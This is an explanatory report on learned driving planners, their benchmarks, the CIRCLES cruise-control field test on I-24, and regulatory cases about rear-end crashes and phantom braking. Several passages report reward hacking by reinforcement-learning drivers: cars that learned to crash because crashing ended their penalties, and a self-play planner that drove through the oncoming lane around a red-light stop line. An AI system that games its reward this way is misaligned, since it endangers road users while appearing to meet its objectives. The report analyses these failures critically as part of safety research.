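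On Val14, CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic, the best of the purely learned planners in the comparison. PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1. CaRL lost slightly more points for collisions, 2.6 and 2.9 out of 100, compared with 1.9 and 2.1 for PDM-Closed. CaRL took 14 milliseconds per decision, while PDM-Closed took 104. A version of CaRL with twice as much training scored 93.1 in IDM traffic, higher than PDM-Closed. Peng and colleagues did not include CaRL in their tests with learned traffic.

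This is strong evidence that a planner can work without a formula for braking. It still depends on rules, but they are now in the reward: do not collide, do not run red lights, keep to the speed limit, keep a sufficient time to collision and drive comfortably. The reward also closely follows the benchmark's scoring, as PDM-Closed's formula does.

The reward penalizes crashes only lightly by Knox and colleagues' test. A car that crashes halfway along an otherwise perfect route earns 49 points (50 for progress minus 1 for the crash), while a parked car earns nothing. In nuPlan, a small bonus for every moment without a major failure changes these totals. Completing the route earns 100 points, so a planner that can avoid the crash earns more by avoiding it and finishing.

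### Self-play

In self-play, one network controls all the traffic in a simulation and learns from every vehicle at once. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a planner this way over 1.6 billion km in a simulator called Gigaflow, without using recordings of human driving. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost under $8,000, based on the team's figure of less than $5 per million km.

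The reward covers reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk. It has no term for following distance. Each simulated driver has random reward weights, so the network must handle reckless drivers as well as careful ones.

According to Jaeger and colleagues, the planner scored 93.8 on Val14 in IDM traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each of its 15 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios. In nine, another road user appeared inside the car's outline because of faulty data. In four, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car, and in two, another driver ran a red light. In a second benchmark, Waymax, the planner had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged five of these to be avoidable and the planner's fault.

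These are the team's own judgements, though they published videos of the incidents. Their figure of more than 3 million km between incidents comes from simulated traffic where copies of the same network drive every car. That distance is equivalent to 17.5 years of continuous driving at an average of about 20 km/h, so the figure is weak evidence about motorway driving.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed the same approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their planner sometimes broke traffic rules that were missing from the reward or badly expressed in it. They penalized crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the planner sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. They gave no reward for stopping at stop signs, and the planner generally stopped at them only when another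 vehicle was coming.

They also staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59 per cent of them the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the planner changed the outcome only once. Both cars used the same network, so they had learned to cooperate in their own way, but a human on the main road would not expect to stop. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this mismatch as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, because a planner that has only maximized its reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

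Some failures were car-following errors. In 14 per cent of the 56 Waymax failures that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, the planner hit a vehicle that had braked ahead of it or while coming from the side. Their best planner collided in 2.2 per cent of Waymax scenarios, compared with 0.43 per cent for Apple's. Their planner's network was about a tenth the size of Apple's and had 57 years of simulated experience instead of 9,500, so more training might remove many of these errors. Sisask and colleagues expect to need both more scale and more explicit traffic rules.

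PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries and uses self-play, describes a learned planner that proposes several paths and a separate safety layer that screens them for collisions before the lorry follows one.

### Textbook planners with learned perception

The planners in nuPlan, CaRL and Gigaflow receive the positions of other vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to a network that drives from simulated images. Look instead examined hand-written planning that uses learned perception.

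Look started with UniAD, a learned system that detects objects in camera images, forecasts their movements and marks the drivable road, then uses a learned planner to choose a path. He kept the perception unchanged and replaced the planner with sixteen textbook planners, each combining one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to decide how to drive along it. He ran the tests in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images and inserts extra cars into 436 scenarios.

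Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the other seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. It first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimizes the car's motion and compares the car's planned position with the forecast position of every other car at each moment. The runner-up scored 41.0. Both gains over UniAD's planner had a standard error of 1.4 points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

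In one scenario, the car ahead was travelling at 2 m/s. UniAD's planner ran into the back of it, while the best textbook planner slowed down and followed. In another, a car stood still 20 m ahead, and UniAD's planner hit it after four seconds. Across the 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the textbook planner hit it in 13.

Look tested UniAD's planner and the best textbook planner with the same perception system, which made it possible to separate some planning errors from perception errors. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route, so perception was good enough for a different planner to avoid the crash. In 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and the test cannot show whether perception or planning was at fault.

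Caution explains part of the result, since all sixteen textbook planners had fewer collisions per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route. Slowness is not the main reason for the best planner's result, because it gained 14.6 points in scenarios where the two cars initially drove at nearly the same speed and only 4.0 where it was much slower.

The textbook planner brought no improvement when another car steered straight at the vehicle, because its collision check relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not anticipate the turn. It also did not beat WA-JEPA, a newer learned system that scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

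## A learned cruise controller on a Tennessee highway

Those benchmarks tested planners only in simulation. In November 2022, CIRCLES, a consortium of universities and carmakers, sent about 100 real cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Most of them ran a cruise controller trained by reinforcement learning to damp stop-and-go waves, so that everyone on the road would use less fuel. Ameli, McQuade and colleagues (2024), in *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium*, call it the largest mobile traffic control experiment up to that time.

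### How a wave grows

Stop-and-go waves can form without an accident or a narrower road. When a car slows slightly, the follower reacts late and the gap shrinks. To restore the gap, the follower has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while, so the car behind it faces a larger slowdown. Ameli and colleagues describe an experiment with 22 cars on a 230 m ring road, in which small speed variations grew into a travelling wave in this way.

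A line of cars is string-stable if speed changes shrink as they pass from car to car. This is a stricter requirement than the local stability of a single follower, as the linear model from the RACER study illustrates. If the leader's speed swings with frequency $\omega$, the follower's swing is larger by a factor $G$:

$$G^2 = \frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1-\omega^2)^2 + (k_2+k_1\tau)^2\omega^2}$$

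$G$ never exceeds 1 if $k_1\tau^2 + 2k_2\tau \ge 2$. With the values fitted to a production ACC at its maximum gap, the left side is 0.63. With these values, if the leader's speed swings by 1 m/s once a minute, the first follower's swings by 1.23 m/s and the tenth follower's by almost 8 m/s. To be string-stable, the ACC would have to respond to relative speed 3.6 times as strongly. These numbers are only illustrative because the model fitted the maximum-gap setting poorly, but Ameli and colleagues also describe traditional ACC as string-unstable.

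One car can interrupt the chain by leaving a larger gap, which absorbs the slowdown. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a 260 m ring. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a wave developed after about 90 seconds, died out soon after one car switched to automatic control, and came back when its driver took over again.

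A ring has no lane changes, though, and one car in 21 is nearly 5 per cent of the traffic. On I-24, the team expected its cars to make up only 1 to 3 per cent, according to *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023).

### Training behind recorded waves

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe how they trained the controllers. An instrumented car recorded its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them on drives along a 14.5 km stretch of I-24. In the simulator, the first car replays one of these recordings. A car with the learned controller follows it, and then a line of cars controlled by the IDM, with parameters that make them string-unstable.

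The team first developed a policy that commands acceleration directly. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on four recordings with pronounced waves, in 50-second pieces, with 24 IDM cars behind the learned one. The policy receives both cars' speeds, the gap and the follower's recent speeds. It also receives target speeds for the road ahead from a central program called the speed planner, which uses live traffic data that are about three minutes old. The reward at each step is

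$$r = -0.06\,\bar E - 0.02\,a^2 - 0.6\,\mathbb{1}[\text{gap outside limits}] - 0.005\,\frac{s}{v}$$

where $\bar E$ is the average fuel use of the learned car and the 24 behind it. The last term discourages long headways and applies only at gaps above 10 m and speeds above 1 m/s. Without any penalty for large gaps, the cheapest behaviour would be to stop and burn almost nothing.

Earlier designs had failed in simulation. In the first, the reward consisted only of penalties for fuel use and acceleration, and the cars learned to crash because crashing ended the penalties. The cruise-control reward in the MathWorks tutorial has the same weakness. The second design added one point per step and a penalty for leaving the gap limits, but cars still crashed. The crashes stopped with the third design, which counted the fuel used by the whole line of cars, looked further ahead and included the leader's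 past speeds. The team made these changes together, so the results do not show which one mattered.

The first design had no gap limits in its inputs or reward, so it is the closest published case to a test of the policy without such limits. Jang and colleagues report neither a crash rate for this design nor results for a later policy with its limits removed.

### The failsafe on acceleration

In the later acceleration version, two hand-written rules override the network. One accelerates the car at 1.5 m/s² when the gap exceeds both 120 m and six seconds of travel. The other brakes at 3 m/s² when the gap falls to

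$$s_{\min} = 6\left[\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)v + 1 - v_l\right] = 6 + 0.8v + 6\,(v-v_l)$$

This amounts to 6 m, plus the distance the car travels in 0.8 s, plus the distance by which the gap would shrink in 6 s at the current speeds. For two cars at 30 m/s, it gives 30 m. For a car approaching a stationary one at 30 m/s, it gives 210 m. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 150 m, so the rule works in the case where the linear RACER model crashed.

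Like the 2020 rule by Zhu and colleagues, this rule brakes too gently to avoid hitting a leader that brakes hard. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it after 3.5 s with a speed difference of 17 m/s, even if the follower reacts immediately. Jang and colleagues included the rule mainly to improve training and relied on other failsafes on the road. Lichtlé and colleagues also mention an extra safety wrapper for real cars.

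The extra protection is necessary because direct acceleration commands replace the car's own, including those from its safety systems, as Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, explain. For the Toyotas in the test fleet, which accepted such commands, the team wrote a controller by hand:

$$a = \min\left(a_{\text{safe}},\ a_{\text{target}},\ a_{\text{anticipation}}\right)$$

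The first term comes from a safe-distance formula, the second moves the car's speed toward the speed planner's target, and the third is based on the predicted motion of the car ahead. The car applies the lowest of the three values, so the second and third terms cannot make it brake less than the first requires.

### Commands through the car's own cruise control

Most of the fleet were Nissan Rogues, and the team trained a different policy for them. This policy changes the settings of the production ACC electronically, much as a driver does with the buttons on the steering wheel. The ACC then chooses the acceleration.

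| Limit | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Gap setting | one of three, roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 s |
| Speed setting, relative to the last second's average speed | at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above |
| Speed setting, overall | 20 to 73 mph (32 to 117 km/h) |
| Production ACC | follows the leader with its own sensors and safety functions |
| Location | policy active only on westbound I-24 |
| Driver | steers and supervises |

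The deployed policy's only information about the vehicle ahead is a yes-or-no signal for whether one is within about 80 m. The team removed the gap and the leader's speed from the inputs so that the same design would work on more types of car. The other inputs are the car's own speed, the current settings, recent driving history and the speed planner's targets. The policy suggests how fast to travel and how much room to leave, and the carmaker's ACC does the following, so the policy is not a car-following model in the sense of the earlier sections.

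The policy has even less influence in very slow traffic. When the car's average speed is 15 mph or less, the upper limit on the speed setting is at most 20 mph, which is also the lowest permitted setting. The speed setting is then always 20 mph, and the policy can change only the gap setting.

The limits are looser when the policy lowers the speed setting. A car travelling at 70 mph can receive a setting of 55 mph, and the permitted range moves down as the car slows. Repeated low outputs could bring it to 20 mph on an open highway. The relative limit, which the team added after feedback from drivers, makes such a slowdown more gradual but doesn't prevent it.

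The policy had also trained with only an approximate model of the ACC, which Lee and colleagues fitted to a Nissan Leaf and assumed was close enough for the other cars. Researchers are still working on such mismatches. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) varies a simulated car's mass, drag, engine response and tyre grip to prepare a wave-damping policy for real vehicles.

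### Five mornings in November

A driver sat in every car. Of the 702 people who responded to the team's announcement, 170 completed the in-person training. Each morning they had a safety briefing, and staff talked them through switching on the cruise control. They then drove loops of about seven miles each way in assigned lanes, without changing lanes in the test zone. Staff at the headquarters monitored the equipment in every car.

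The learned controller ran on most of the fleet on only three of the five days:

| Day | Main fleet | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | production ACC; five cars tested the policy | delayed ACC response; missing speed targets; speed setting of 59 mph at a full stop |
| Tuesday | none, because of bad weather; eight cars tested the policy | none listed |
| Wednesday | learned policy, over 80 cars | some eastbound positions read as westbound; speed planner offline for about 10 minutes |
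| Thursday | learned policy, over 80 cars | speed planner slow or not responding |
| Friday | learned policy, 100 cars by the team's count | none listed |

Monday's fault shows why commanding an ACC is safer than commanding the engine directly. If a car standing in a queue sent a request for 59 mph straight to the engine, it could crash. As an ACC setting, 59 mph is only a maximum speed, and the ACC still has to keep its distance from the car ahead. The team changed the limits on the speed setting the next day.

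### Smoother traffic and less fuel

Before the test, Jang and colleagues compared several controllers in simulations in which 4 per cent of the cars were automated. The deployed policy combines two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for higher speeds, because the low-speed network slowed free-flowing traffic by more than a quarter. The table compares this policy with the most fuel-efficient version of Microaccel, a controller not trained by reinforcement learning, on average fuel economy (in miles per US gallon) and average speed.

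| Simulated traffic | IDM only | Microaccel | Deployed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 mpg, 11.6 mph | 35.0 mpg, 12.1 mph | 34.6 mpg, 12.7 mph |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 mpg, 40.1 mph | 44.6 mpg, 40.3 mph | 46.0 mpg, 39.3 mph |
| Free flow | 36.9 mpg, 71.9 mph | 43.8 mpg, 61.0 mph | 36.8 mpg, 72.1 mph |

The learned policy was best in the stop-and-go wave, but its lead over Microaccel was small. In free flow, Microaccel saved fuel by driving much more slowly.

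Lane changes reduce the benefit because other drivers move into the gaps. Lichtlé and colleagues tested the acceleration version, again with 4 per cent automated cars. On the recording with the strongest waves, fuel economy improved by 20 per cent without lane changes and 15 per cent with them. On a recording of mostly free-flowing traffic, it improved by 4 to 6 per cent.

The team also tried imitation learning. Human drivers help to cause the waves, so the learner instead copied a controller that had live data about the road ahead. To limit compounding error, the training program used that controller's action as the correct one whenever the learner reached an unfamiliar state. In simulation, the imitator reduced energy use by 14.5 per cent with only local measurements, compared with 16.6 per cent for the original controller. The team did not run the imitator in the road test.

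The effect was harder to measure on the real highway. Cameras along 4.2 miles of I-24 recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, but nobody knows how the same traffic would have moved without the test cars. Jang and colleagues therefore compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active test car. Close behind one, speeds varied less and vehicles burned less fuel on average. In slower traffic on Friday, speeds and accelerations were also less widely spread near a test car. A bell-shaped distribution fitted to them covered a 16 per cent smaller area within 300 m of a test car than from 300 to 600 m behind one.

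These results fit a smoothing effect, but slow traffic could also explain them. Vehicles close behind a test car also drove more slowly, which Jang and colleagues attribute to the gaps that the test cars opened. But all cars are closer together in a jam, so a vehicle in slow traffic is more likely to have a test car just ahead. The study also measured fuel use over time, and a slower car may burn less fuel per second but just as much per mile.

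Comparisons between days are even weaker. Jang and colleagues consider them unreliable because traffic varies so much from day to day, and Tuesday, their baseline without the main fleet, had bad weather. They also contradict themselves about Friday's speeds. In the main text, they report a smaller variance than on Monday and Tuesday, but in the caption of Friday's chart, they report a higher standard deviation than on Tuesday and interpret the increase as smoothing.

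*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), brainai-pro's summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, gives a more favourable figure, with energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. This figure does not cover the whole highway, and it needs the same caution if it comes from the comparison by distance. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) studies more than 500,000 trajectories derived from nine weeks of I-24 recordings in 2024. It examines how much pollution smoother traffic could avoid, rather than how much the 2022 fleet avoided.

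### The ACC's safety and the policy's

The daily log by Jang and colleagues lists no collisions, but it doesn't count how often drivers braked or switched the system off, or how often the ACC held a car below the speed the policy requested. Without those counts, nobody can tell how much of the safety came from the policy itself.

The distance was also short, at 22,752 miles for the whole fleet during the week, including driving with the production ACC. Even if all those miles had been driven under the learned policy without a crash, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about one crash every 7,600 miles, far worse than that of ordinary drivers. The result would also reflect the combined performance of the policy, the ACC and a trained driver on one familiar road.

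The test shows that a learned policy can operate on a busy highway when limited to changing ACC settings. It gives almost no evidence about whether a network could safely control the gap itself, because the network in this test never did so.

The policy mostly affects safety behind the car, where a needless slowdown could surprise another driver. Ameli and colleagues planned to measure how often vehicles braked, but Jang and colleagues report only speeds, accelerations and fuel. The cameras also recorded the vehicles behind the test cars, so researchers could still compare hard braking and short times to collision behind cars running the policy with those behind cars running ordinary ACC on Monday. Differences in traffic between days would limit that comparison too.

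## Rear-end crashes and false braking on public roads

Vehicles that companies sell or operate as taxis cover far more distance than the Tennessee test fleet did. When one of them brakes too late, or for no reason, the case can reach the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its files describe the car's behaviour in some detail, but the companies rarely disclose whether the part that failed was a trained network or hand-written code.

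### The bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives the sequence:

1. The bus pulled out of a stop in front of the car, and the car's software detected both sections.
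2. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front section from the car's sensors.
3. The software continued to predict that the hidden front section was moving forward, and that the rear section would move with it.
4. The bus slowed down, and the car began to brake too late.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the car was travelling at about 10 mph when it hit the bus, and called the bus's behaviour reasonable and predictable (quoted in Claims Journal, 2023). The car may have braked only slightly too late. If the bus was stationary and the car was braking at 6 m/s², the car needed another 1.7 m to stop. If it had been travelling at 10 m/s before braking, it could have avoided the crash by braking 0.2 s earlier.

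The car had detected the bus but failed to predict how it would move. Cruise does not disclose whether the prediction came from a trained network. The company did use machine learning for prediction. The conference organiser MLconf advertised a talk on its "Continuous Learning Machine", which Cruise built to anticipate rare behaviour by other road users. But a hand-written assumption that the two halves of a bus move together could have caused the same mistake.

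Cruise traced the fault to software it had released on 12 January. It updated all its vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash, and filed a voluntary recall covering 300 of them on 3 April. Cruise found no other collisions with this cause and determined that the updated software would not repeat the error. It did not publish the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update corrected only the prediction for articulated vehicles or also added a general check on the vehicle ahead.

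NHTSA was already investigating Cruise for the opposite problem. In three incidents, other vehicles had run into the back of Cruise cars that braked hard, according to The Truth About Cars (*GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash*).

### Phantom braking in Teslas

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car slows down sharply with nothing in its way. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating it in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The investigation covered cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, but not the separate emergency braking function. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything.

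In a typical complaint described in NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop. NHTSA found no collisions and judged that the slowdowns did not bring following vehicles close enough to cause one.

These slowdowns vary widely in severity. Losing 10 mph over three seconds takes gentle braking of 1.5 m/s², while losing 20 mph in one second takes 8.9 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake. If the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later, the gap shrinks by 4.5 m in the first case and 8.9 m in the second. A driver following at 30 m/s with a headway of 1.26 s has a gap of 38 m, which is easily enough in either case. With a headway of 0.3 s, the gap is only 9 m, and the cars would almost touch in the second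 case. NHTSA's judgement therefore depends on the driver behind leaving a reasonable gap and on the Tesla having a driver who can cut the braking short, whereas a driverless taxi has nobody to do so.

Complaints to NHTSA totaled 99 at the end of 2021 and 314 when the investigation opened. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem. New complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Since NHTSA received 1,182 complaints in total, roughly 800 must have arrived between the opening of the investigation and the end of 2023. The updates evidently did not stop the complaints at once, although some owners may have been reporting older events. NHTSA also noticed that complaints coincided with news coverage, so the counts partly reflect publicity.

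Some of Tesla's data matched its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and many drivers described sunny roads with shadows on them. Both suggest that the cars mistook something harmless for an obstacle. Tesla uses neural networks to interpret camera images, but NHTSA does not identify the part that failed or state whether it was learned. Hand-written braking logic that reacted too strongly to a doubtful detection would produce the same complaints. NHTSA also notes that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

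### Phantom braking in Hondas

The Honda investigations concern emergency braking, which can slow a car much more than the braking in a typical Tesla complaint. NHTSA opened the first in February 2022 and upgraded it in April 2024 to an engineering analysis, the stage it must complete before it can demand a recall. A second investigation, of the Insight and Passport, reached the same stage in January 2025.

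| | Tesla Model 3 and Y | Honda CR-V and Accord | Honda Insight and Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 695,000 | about 3 million | 295,125 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 | 106 |
| Reports from all sources | 25,900 | 2,876 | 475 |
| Reported crashes | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Latest known stage | closed, June 2026 | engineering analysis, April 2024 | engineering analysis, January 2025 |

(Carrier Management (2024) describes the 2,876 reports as consumer complaints. But NHTSA counted 1,294 complaints of its own at the time, so the larger figure is presumably the total from all sources after it removed duplicates.)

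Tesla had about 39 times as many reports of false braking per car as Honda had for the CR-V and Accord, but none of Tesla's reports included a crash. If crashes had been as common in Tesla's reports as in Honda's, Tesla's would have included more than 400 crashes. The severity of the braking probably explains part of the difference. Companies also collect reports in different ways, and NHTSA has not established that false braking caused the Honda crashes.

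Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records complaints from many owners that dealers could not reproduce the braking or described it as normal. In April 2026, a jury found for Honda in a class action over the 2017–2019 CR-V and the 2018–2020 Accord. According to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*, the company argued that an imperfect system is not necessarily legally defective and that the owner's manual warned of the system's limitations.

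Three months later, Honda offered a software update for the same model years. The first version of American Honda's service bulletin, *Product Update* (2026), was dated 24 July and attributed unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues". A week later, the company issued a second version that omitted this admission and described the update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how strongly the car slows down. The new description also covered adaptive cruise control and the system that keeps the car from leaving the road.

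The update leaves out the newer cars in NHTSA's investigation, which extends through model year 2022, and it is not a recall. Both engineering analyses still appear to be open. Neither Honda nor NHTSA says whether any part of the braking system was learned, and "software programming issues" could describe a badly trained detector or a badly chosen threshold.

### Investigations of end-to-end driving

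An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and pedal commands. It has no separate car-following function for an investigator to examine. Tesla moved FSD to this design in early 2024.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility, covering about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the problem as a failure to detect that visibility had deteriorated and to warn the driver. NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, which may mean either that it dropped the matter or that it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis.

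Visibility matters for rear-end crashes because a car must see its leader to keep a safe gap, but the alleged fault is in recognising poor visibility, not in deciding how hard to brake. The investigation also includes cars from as early as 2016, and any crash before 2024 would have involved FSD's older software. Another investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns FSD cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane, which has even less to do with car-following.

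The phantom-braking investigation offers some indirect evidence because it covered FSD and continued for more than two years after the switch. Complaints kept falling during that time, so the new design apparently did not bring the problem back on a large scale in those cars. However, NHTSA did not separate the complaints by software version, and many of the cars may never have used FSD.

US companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance to NHTSA, which is how the agency learned of the poor-visibility cases. They do not have to report the distance driven with each system, so the reports cannot show whether end-to-end networks hit the car ahead more or less often than other systems do.

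### Rules around a learned planner

Companies that put learned planners on the road have generally kept some hand-written rules to constrain them. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes a single neural network that planned the car's path on public roads, followed by a small rule-based layer. If the network planned a stop too close to a red light, the layer moved the stopping point back to a minimum distance. The layer guaranteed certain behaviour while the engineers kept improving the network, so they did not have to fix every problem by retraining.

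The collision check on PlusAI's lorries works in a similar way. NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA has a more extensive safeguard. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, while a complete conventional driving system runs in parallel as a backup.

Another option is to limit the commands sent to the car. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program by comma.ai, uses a learned driving model, and separate code checks the program's commands to the car. On Toyotas, this code blocks any acceleration above 2 m/s² and any braking harder than 3.5 m/s². The braking limit makes phantom braking less dangerous, since one second of it slows the car by at most 3.5 m/s (8 mph). But stopping from 30 m/s at that rate takes 129 m, compared with 56 m at 8 m/s². In an emergency, the driver or the car's own emergency braking system has to provide the harder braking.

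A collision check can remove this conflict only if it has reliable information about the leader. Even a perfect safe-distance rule would have let Cruise's car continue if it had used the planner's prediction that the bus was moving forward. A check on the measured distance to the back of the bus, and on how fast that distance was shrinking, would not have depended on the hidden front section, but it would also have braked more often for vehicles that were about to move away. Companies seldom publish enough detail to show which inputs their safety layers use, how often the layers intervene, or how many of those interventions are unnecessary.

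### Minimum distances in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car follows traffic on a motorway and the driver does not have to watch the road continuously. It is the clearest case of a law that prescribes how a car must follow. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system has to adjust its speed to keep at least these distances:

| Speed (km/h) | Minimum headway (s) | Minimum gap (m) |
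|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 10.8 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 15.6 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 20.8 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 26.7 |

The original regulation limited the system to 60 km/h. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, and above 60 km/h the system must keep the following distance that the country's traffic law requires.

The regulation also requires the car to avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless that leader has just cut in and made the gap too short. At 60 km/h, the minimum gap makes this feasible. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower at only 6 m/s², their stopping distances differ by 5.8 m. The remaining 20.9 m give the follower about 1.25 s to react. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would use the same kind of calculation to set the distance, whereas the regulation fixes it in advance.

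For a slower car that cuts in, the regulation draws a line between crashes that the system must prevent and those that it may not be able to. The system has to avoid a collision if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s and the time to collision, as that car enters the lane, exceeds

$$\frac{v - v_l}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ s}$$

The first part of the limit is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² is just enough, and the second allows for a delay. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. An automated car therefore cannot rely on its minimum distance alone, and must also be able to brake hard when another driver reduces that distance.

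### The US braking standard

The US standard for automatic emergency braking prescribes no following distance. It mainly tests whether the car stops in time, so the same tests apply whether a network or a hand-written rule decides to brake. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the system to work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h, and requires the car to avoid contact in three situations on a dry test track:

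| Vehicle ahead | Test car's speed, no driver braking | Test car's speed, driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Travelling at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Braking at 0.3–0.5 g from the same speed, 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

Testers can pick any value within each range, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to a single test. The most difficult combination in the last row is a 12 m gap at 80 km/h, a headway of 0.54 s, with the leader braking at 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²). A test car that can brake at 8 m/s² has to begin full braking within about 1.4 s after the leader starts to brake.

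Two further tests check for false braking, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate 2.4 m wide and 3.7 m long, like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary cars 4.5 m apart. Any automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (2.45 m/s²) to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

These tests would probably miss much of what Tesla owners complained about. A car could brake for the plate at 2.4 m/s² for two seconds, lose 11 mph, and still pass. The tests also don't include shadows on a sunny motorway. A manufacturer could remove false braking in both test scenes and still sell cars that brake falsely elsewhere. The UN's ban on emergency braking in normal driving covers more situations, but nobody can test them all.

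Carmakers have opposed the US standard since NHTSA issued it in 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) recounts that the head of the carmakers' trade association predicted it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the government reviewed the rule.

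Most new cars must comply with the automatic emergency braking rule from 1 September 2029, and those from small manufacturers a year later. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argued that the technology had progressed less than expected. The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected to the delay in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The legal deadline remains 2029 until NHTSA adopts the change, although the title of the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests a final decision.

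### The UN's newer rules for automated driving

The UN's global rules of June 2026 cover automated driving much more broadly than Regulation 157. Their standard for following another vehicle is a competent human driver rather than a table of distances. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Authorities assess that argument, audit how the company manages safety, and combine the results with track tests, road tests and reports from cars in use.

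This approach suits learned systems better in one respect, because a network may keep a safe gap that varies with the situation in ways no table covers. It also depends more on which evidence the manufacturer chooses to present. A company could present a long run of clean simulations, like the one Prebet and colleagues' second network completed, and leave out the kind of search that exposed that network's faults.
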